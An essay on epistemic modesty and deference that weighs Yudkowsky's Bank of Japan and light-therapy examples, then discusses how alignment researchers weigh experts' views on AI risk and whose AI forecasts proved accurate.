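In December 2024 the Bank published a review of 25 years of its own policy. Kazuo Ueda, who succeeded Kuroda as governor, summarised the findings in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy* (Ueda, 2024). He said the measures had pushed up activity and prices "to some extent". Inflation had stayed under 2%, he said, because people kept assuming for a long time that prices and wages wouldn't rise, and because more women and older people took jobs, which held wages down. Yudkowsky's friend John had suggested the low number of women in paid work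 as a possible rival explanation for the slump, and that number was rising during the experiment.

In *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, a Reuters report on the review, Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) wrote that the Bank found the easing too weak to anchor inflation at 2%. Kiuchi (2025), an economist who served on the Bank's Policy Board for five years from 2012, thinks the review barely studied the side effects, such as distorted markets and weaker fiscal discipline. His view is closer to John's than to Yudkowsky's, because he believes that Japan's underlying problem was slower productivity growth, which a central bank can't fix.

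Japan's inflation has since risen, and on 30 October 2026 the Bank announced that underlying inflation had "generally" reached 2%, nearly 14 years after it set the target, as reported in Xinhua's *Japan's central bank keeps interest rate unchanged, says inflation target generally achieved* (2026). In September the Bank had raised its interest rate to 1.25%, the highest in 31 years, and a month after the announcement Ueda said it would consider raising it again, possibly as soon as December, according to Nippon.com's *BOJ to Weigh Further Rate Hikes Including in Dec* (2026).

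This is weak evidence for the policy of 2013, because Ueda says firms changed how they set wages and prices in response to a surge in import prices after the pandemic began, on top of a growing labour shortage. Inflation hasn't made Japan's economy grow fast either. For fiscal 2027 the Bank forecasts core inflation of 2.6% and real growth of 0.7%. The theory of sticky wages doesn't predict fast growth, since new money can only restore output that a shortage of money was holding back.

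### What an outsider could have known

Yudkowsky's claim to have known rests on his choice of Sumner, who looks right about the direction. Sumner looks even better on nominal GDP (total spending, not adjusted for inflation), the measure that matters most to his theory. Ueda reports that Japan's nominal GDP rose by only 4% in total from 2000 to 2019. Barnett put its growth at about 2% a year from 2013 to 2017, so it must have shrunk slightly over the other years. One reader concluded that Yudkowsky had picked the right expert but checked him against the wrong number. Barnett thought this was a reason for caution, because an outsider who finds a good expert can still misunderstand what the expert is claiming.

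Success in Japan would also be little evidence that Yudkowsky is right in his other disagreements with experts, because, as he concedes, governments try only the most respectable of an amateur's ideas. A commenter on *Inadequacy and Modesty* suggested letting people bet separately on Japan's growth if the Bank adopts a policy and if it doesn't, so that the prices would show what bettors think of untried ideas. But such markets normally refund bets on a policy that is never adopted, so a critic could still win only on ideas that somebody had adopted.

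Yudkowsky also says he cherry-picked the example. Barnett thinks this makes the error more significant, since Japan was presumably one of the best cases Yudkowsky could think of. Others replied that Japan only illustrates the argument about incentives. They are right that the error doesn't refute that argument, which is only that a mistake by the Bank would be unsurprising. The error does more to weaken another claim in the chapter, that a sophisticated reader can accept a blogger's analysis as decisive without much self-doubt.

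### The 130 light bulbs

The lamps gave a clearer result, though for only one person. Yudkowsky put 65 bulbs in the living room and 65 in his wife's bedroom, each about as bright as a 60-watt incandescent bulb, for a total of roughly 100,000 lumens. The bedroom lights had to come on at 7:30 a.m., before she woke. Her symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015. The next winter she spent most of her time under fewer lights and got only partial relief, but she suffered much less than before and had no suicidal thoughts.

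You'd expect weaker relief under fewer lights if the light was responsible. But people often try drastic remedies after an unusually bad spell, and the following winter might have been better anyway. The lamps also changed several things at once. *The Efficacy of Light Therapy in the Treatment of Mood Disorders* pooled randomised trials of light therapy up to 2003. In eight studies, bright light reduced the symptoms of seasonal depression with an effect size of 0.84, meaning treated patients ended up about 0.84 standard deviations better off than the comparison group. Dawn simulation, in which a lamp brightens the bedroom before the sleeper wakes, had an effect size of 0.73 in five studies, so the timer may have mattered as much as the number of bulbs.

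A randomised trial also supports lighting a whole room. In *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder*, 13 of the 24 people treated improved by at least half, compared with none of the 24 in the control group. A month later, with the two groups merged, 39 of 47 had improved that much. But these were mild cases, and the trial doesn't show whether more light helps someone with severe depression for whom a lightbox has failed.

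Yudkowsky writes that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, because most treatments for depression don't. But he expects it to work often enough to be worth trying in severe cases that have resisted other treatment.

Several commenters on the chapter discussed whether medicine overlooks such simple ideas. One thought that you are rarely the first to try something, but that a remedy nobody can patent may never reach your family doctor. Another had researched a condition for which higher doses of a standard treatment helped more, and had found no sign that anyone had tried a dose high enough to bring patients' test results to normal. A third, by contrast, described a hormone drug whose makers had picked the dose arbitrarily. Doctors gave far too much of it for decades, and many patients died. Raising the dose of a treatment that works is sometimes a good idea, but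 it needs to be tested, and it helps if the test is safe.

Yudkowsky's test was also cheap, and he didn't have to believe that doctors were wrong to run it. Suppose that relief from the depression was worth $20,000 to the couple, an invented but reasonable figure. Spending $600 on bulbs then makes sense if the chance of success is above 3%, while believing that they will work requires a chance above 50%. If the bulbs fail, the couple can take them down and have lost $600. A central bank can't try a new policy on one household and return to the old one if it fails.

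A modest person could have bought the bulbs too, because Lewis allows people to explore ideas they don't believe in. They would have decided against it only if modesty led them to put the chance that the bulbs would work below 3%, for example by arguing that doctors would surely have found the cure already. Yudkowsky's analysis of incentives is useful here because it gives him a reason to reject that argument.

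### The rest of his record

Yudkowsky also admits two failures in the chapter, endorsing Taubes and losing a bet on AI progress. Taubes is the closer parallel to Japan, because in both cases Yudkowsky was convinced by a critic of the established view, whereas the AI bet was in his own field. His trust in Taubes was misplaced, unlike his trust in Sumner. One possible difference is that he had already seen the economists he trusted make correct predictions.

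In the comments on Lewis's essay, Yudkowsky's defender said that Yudkowsky and his circle had a really strong overall track record, which was good evidence against modesty. Lewis saw one big win, on AI, and little else, and the book's two main examples didn't improve what he called his "pretty autumnal view". He had noticed that specialists in religion, animal consciousness, quantum mechanics and free will were usually unimpressed by the arguments popular among rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, even when the specialists agreed with the conclusions. Another commenter said that this didn't match his experience of talking to physicists.

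The defender replied that good ideas can take decades to spread through a field, so the specialists may not have absorbed these yet. Lewis thought decision theory, Yudkowsky's own subject, counted against this. Some academic decision theorists had attended MIRI's workshops or read its papers, and their reactions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. He admitted that most of these disputes were far from settled, and that specialists would react in much the same way whether the rationalists were ahead of them or merely overconfident. He leaned towards overconfidence because he found it implausible that so many fields could be so badly wrong.

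## Whom alignment researchers defer to

Lewis concedes that Yudkowsky's circle had one big win, on AI, which is also an example in *Inadequacy and Modesty*. Before 2015 almost nobody in academia worked on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A modest person might have concluded that there was nothing useful to do. In an inadequacy analysis, you first ask whether academics would have gained anything by trying, because researchers can neglect a good problem when working on it won't win them a job or a grant. So the empty field was poor evidence against alignment research, but it wasn't evidence in favour either, since academics also neglect imaginary or hopeless problems.

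### When the experts are sceptical

By 2017 many AI researchers had an opinion about the danger, often a sceptical one. The commenter who had wanted to stop treating certain philosophers as peers raised this with Lewis as a hard case. He found the AI researchers' arguments very weak and thought modesty would move him further towards their view than the arguments deserved. Lewis answered that expertise on AI is tricky to weigh, but that he saw no harm in moving towards the sceptics anyway, because people who follow experts usually do better than those who follow non-experts.

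A weak argument can also fail to show why someone holds a belief. *The problem of graceful deference* describes people who are uneasy about reprogenetics, the use of reproductive technology to influence children's genes. When someone answers one of their objections, they stay uneasy and think of another. They may be determined to oppose reprogenetics whatever anyone says, or have sound intuitions, and you can't tell which from their objections alone.

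Another commenter thought the disagreement about AI was smaller than it looked. He pointed to a survey in which AI researchers' probabilities for events such as an intelligence explosion weren't very different from those of effective altruists. He thought the researchers were just more inclined to ignore anything with less than about a 10% chance, or didn't think human extinction mattered so much more than other problems. If he was right, a modest person could have accepted the researchers' probabilities and still worked on AI risk, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on how much effort a 5% chance of disaster deserves.

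The people who build AI now sound more worried. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter doesn't show what share of researchers agree with it, and some signatories may have gone to work on AI because they were already worried.

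The economist Philip Trammell wrote an essay in 2023 on whether effective altruists should trust one another more than they trust outsiders. He thinks a group's unusual belief deserves extra weight if its members started with ordinary opinions and changed them after learning something, but not if the group just attracted people who were inclined to believe it. Someone who has followed the group for years may know which happened when outsiders don't. On AI risk he sees some of both, so he would give effective altruists' opinions only slightly more weight than other people's. He would give their opinions significantly more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because he thinks most of the believers, himself included, were persuaded by research.

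If you follow the experts, you'll also change your mind as late as they do. Lewis's rule would have kept you fairly sceptical in 2017 and made you more worried by 2026. You could still have worked on alignment in 2017, since he allows people to explore ideas they don't believe, but you might have found it hard to stay motivated.

### "Form an inside view"

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), Neel Nanda recalls that when he entered the field, people told him to form an inside view rather than work on something because smarter people cared about it. He thought he had to decide for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was useful, although many smart people in the field contradicted each other. He found this so stressful that he almost gave up. Nanda describes himself as an anxious person, so his reaction may not be typical,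 though one reader replied that they too had felt it was low-status to have no inside view. Doing three internships helped him, as did meeting a researcher at OpenAI who had started without clear views and developed them through his work.

Nanda doubts that forming an inside view will make your beliefs much truer. He recommends Lewis's essay as a good argument for deferring, and he finds it easy to identify people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem longer. In a shorter account the same year, he suggested picking one of five leading alignment researchers at random and believing everything that person believes. He predicted that this would be more accurate than the vast majority of inside views, which feel true more often than they are true.

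Nanda still values inside views, mainly because they motivate him and improve his research. Suppose ten good researchers all believe different things. Nanda would give each a 10% chance of being right, but he would then choose one at random and adopt that person's views completely. He doesn't have to believe that the researcher he picked is right. If results were proportional to time spent, dividing a year equally among the ten approaches would guarantee a tenth of a year's useful work, which is worth as much as a 10% chance of a full year's. But it can take months to learn enough about an approach to contribute anything, so choosing one is better.

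An alignment researcher who commented on the shorter account was surprised by how little it said about research quality, which he considered the main reason to have an inside view. *Dangers of deference* (2022) points out that if you adopt someone's opinion without the details behind it, you can't use it well to decide what to do, or work out how new evidence should change it. A researcher has to make many small decisions that no expert has given an opinion on.

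In *Trusting experts*, a 2018 conference debate, Lewis and Habryka discussed how this applies to students. Oliver Habryka, who works on the design of online discussion platforms, described a mathematics student meeting a strange axiom. The student could accept it because mathematicians do, and go on writing proofs. Habryka expected that a student who objected that it made no sense, and started looking for what else it implied, would become the better mathematician. Lewis agreed. He said that someone who only compares experts and never studies the subject is an epistemic free rider, and that although this can be a useful skill, it won't produce new mathematics. But he complained that people who defend strong opinions as part of learning often give those same opinions, rather than a more modest view, when pressed for what they really believe.

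### How much of this comes from the book

Nanda shares Yudkowsky's interest in thinking for yourself, but his accounts don't show that Yudkowsky's book created the norm of doing so. He cites Lewis and doesn't mention the book or its opening chapter. He attributes the preference for inside views to a "general vibe" among rationalists.

Some who cite the book, such as Lewis, disagree with it. Trammell cites its case against modesty and finds Yudkowsky's advice to give more credit to people with better track records reasonable in practice. But he wants to know how it works in theory when the people who disagree with you also think they have been keeping track of those records.

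The norm and the book may both have come from older habits. Finney's readers, including Yudkowsky, were separating impressions from beliefs nine years before the book. To show that the book changed whom alignment researchers defer to, you would need either people who say it changed their minds or a comparison between researchers who read it and similar ones who didn't.

### Why a group needs both kinds of report

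Lewis also wants people to form impressions, because modest people need something to average. Suppose Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely. The average is about 53%. But if Beatrice first averages her view with Adam's and announces 60%, anyone who averages the three announcements gets 60%. Adam's opinion now makes up half of the result, Charlie's a third, and Beatrice's a sixth.

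Nanda worries about longer chains of deference. In his example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters, and Bob joins because both of them seem convinced. Charlie then sees three believers, although only Alice has examined the question.

One of Lewis's readers simulated a similar process, in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each guess mixes the person's own estimate with the average of the guesses so far. Under the reader's assumptions, individual guesses were usually most accurate when that average made up about 78% of each guess. But the crowd's average then improves slowly. If the first person reports their own estimate, it still makes up 39% of the average after a hundred people have guessed, compared with 1% if nobody deferred.

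The simulation also shows why free-riding is tempting. As long as everyone else defers less than 78%, your guess will be more accurate if you just copy the crowd's average, but then the crowd learns nothing from you.

Lewis's remedy is to tell other people your impression and usually keep your all-things-considered view for your own decisions. Another commenter preferred to hear both, and feared that calls for modesty would lead people to report only the deferential number. Reporting both seems better for alignment, because a funder who has to act now can use a researcher's all-things-considered view, while someone combining several researchers' opinions needs their impressions. It also helps to know the source of a borrowed opinion. Sam Clarke, in an October 2022 post listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Epistemic humility*, asks people who report AI timelines (forecasts of when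 very capable AI will arrive) to be clear about whom they are deferring to.

### A plan worth $275 or $455

A commenter on Trammell's essay argued that all-things-considered probabilities can mislead you even when you calculate them honestly. Suppose you trust the experts as much as yourself, and you think your new plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while they think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you average the chances and the payoffs separately, you get a 50% chance of $550, which is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 by your estimate and $10 by theirs, which average to $455.

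The first method goes wrong because it leaves out the correlation between the plan's chance of working and its value if it works. Both are higher if you're right about the plan. The commenter thinks such correlations are common when people defy a consensus, and concludes that all-things-considered probabilities should rarely guide decisions.

Trammell replied that ordinary probabilities can handle this. If something sticking out of the ground might be a treasure chest or a boulder, you multiply the chance that it's treasure, the chance of digging it up if it is, and the treasure's value. For the plan, there is a 50% chance that your view is right, which contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $450, and a 50% chance that the experts' view is right, which contributes 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 = $5. The total is $455 again. The example shows why you shouldn't average each number separately, but it doesn't count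 against deference, since the correct calculation still gives the experts' view half the weight.

It does show that someone who exaggerates the stakes can dominate the decision even if you give them only half the weight. Nearly all of the $455 comes from your own estimate, and if you had claimed a payoff of $10,000, the plan would seem worth about $4,500. Another commenter pointed out that defying a consensus doesn't always come with a large reward. A pilot who tries a landing method that 99% of pilots reject may gain little if it works and crash the plane if it doesn't.

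### Immodest outside, deferential inside

Lewis thinks effective altruists are too ready to disagree with outside experts, but he also accuses them of "agreement approaching fawning obeisance" to a small set of thought leaders. He thinks this deference leads them to converge on an eccentric and overconfident view.

Rice notes in *Epistemic deference* that a modest person averages the views of the people around them, whereas a deferential person can pick just one person to believe. Someone who accepts everything one alignment researcher says and ignores the rest of the profession is deferential but not modest.

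One reader said this description didn't match his experience. He asked which beliefs had benefited from so much deference, since even utilitarianism has critics among effective altruism's leading figures. He thought effective altruists were better known for arguing than for deferring. He had seen some people defer too much to respected members of their own cliques, but not a whole community converging on one view.

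A good track record might justify trusting the leaders more. Trammell objects, on grounds of epistemic modesty, that outsiders can see the record too, so you need a reason to think you can judge its weight better than they can. One such reason would be inside knowledge of how the leaders reached their views.

### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who seems smart and has spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably thought about it for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the early arguments. But he saw a history of dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions, beginning when Yudkowsky was young and expected that nanotechnology would probably soon kill everyone.

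Garfinkel decided to write after Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die soon. The essay offered little argument, and Garfinkel took the strong reaction to it as evidence of how much people were deferring to Yudkowsky. He also doubted that the person who develops an idea is necessarily the best judge of it, because pioneers can become attached to their theories and may have been early because they were overconfident.

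He later said he hadn't really explained how to weigh the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's experience, so his main claim went further than his evidence. He also said he had used the examples that came to mind first, and had called them cherry-picked without saying how he found them. Comments convinced him that one example, about Yudkowsky's use of theorems on rational choice, could be interpreted more favourably. But he still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

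An alignment researcher objected that this way of judging people favours those who have never made a big claim, since people who do original work in a new field end up with mixed records. The method also favours people who publish their all-things-considered views over those who publish their own impressions, because taking other people's opinions into account corrects some errors. If readers reward the safer reports, they end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but after correcting for that he would still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight, because the main benefit of deferring is learning which ideas to take seriously.

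Garfinkel replied that being innovative is different from giving probability estimates that deserve extra weight. By 2022 effective altruists already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

Another researcher gave an example where the probability matters a great deal. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. If that's right, preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity matters in only one possible future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of all possible futures.

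That is a 5,000-fold difference, but it shrinks quickly if you defer to more than one person. If you give Yudkowsky's 99.99% estimate 30% of the weight and a 50% estimate the rest, pandemic prevention matters in about 35% of futures. If you double Yudkowsky's weight to 60%, it still matters in about 20%. The two researchers came closer to agreement once they discussed dividing resources between people's outlooks in this way. The weights still matter, since reducing someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 redirects a fifth of the resources.

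### Whose AI forecasts did best

In 2018, Habryka expected general reasoning skills to matter more than subject knowledge in many fields. He cited superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, who have often made more accurate predictions than subject experts. He said he would be unsure whether to trust a physicist or a superforecaster even on whether cold fusion is possible, especially if the superforecaster had a week to study it. Lewis expected detailed knowledge to matter more, but said that a modest person should follow whoever has the better record.

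AI experts now have a better record of forecasting AI progress than superforecasters or the public. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that all three groups had underestimated progress, but the experts by less. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he also greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

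The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, even though they have an obvious interest in promising fast progress. That counts against judging forecasters by their incentives alone. But one unexpectedly fast period can make most optimists look good, and many of the forecasts in it aren't independent tests. Todd's results are a reason to give AI experts more weight on how fast AI will improve. They are much weaker evidence about whose estimate of the danger to trust, because someone can misjudge how quickly a technology will advance and still be right about how likely it is to kill people.
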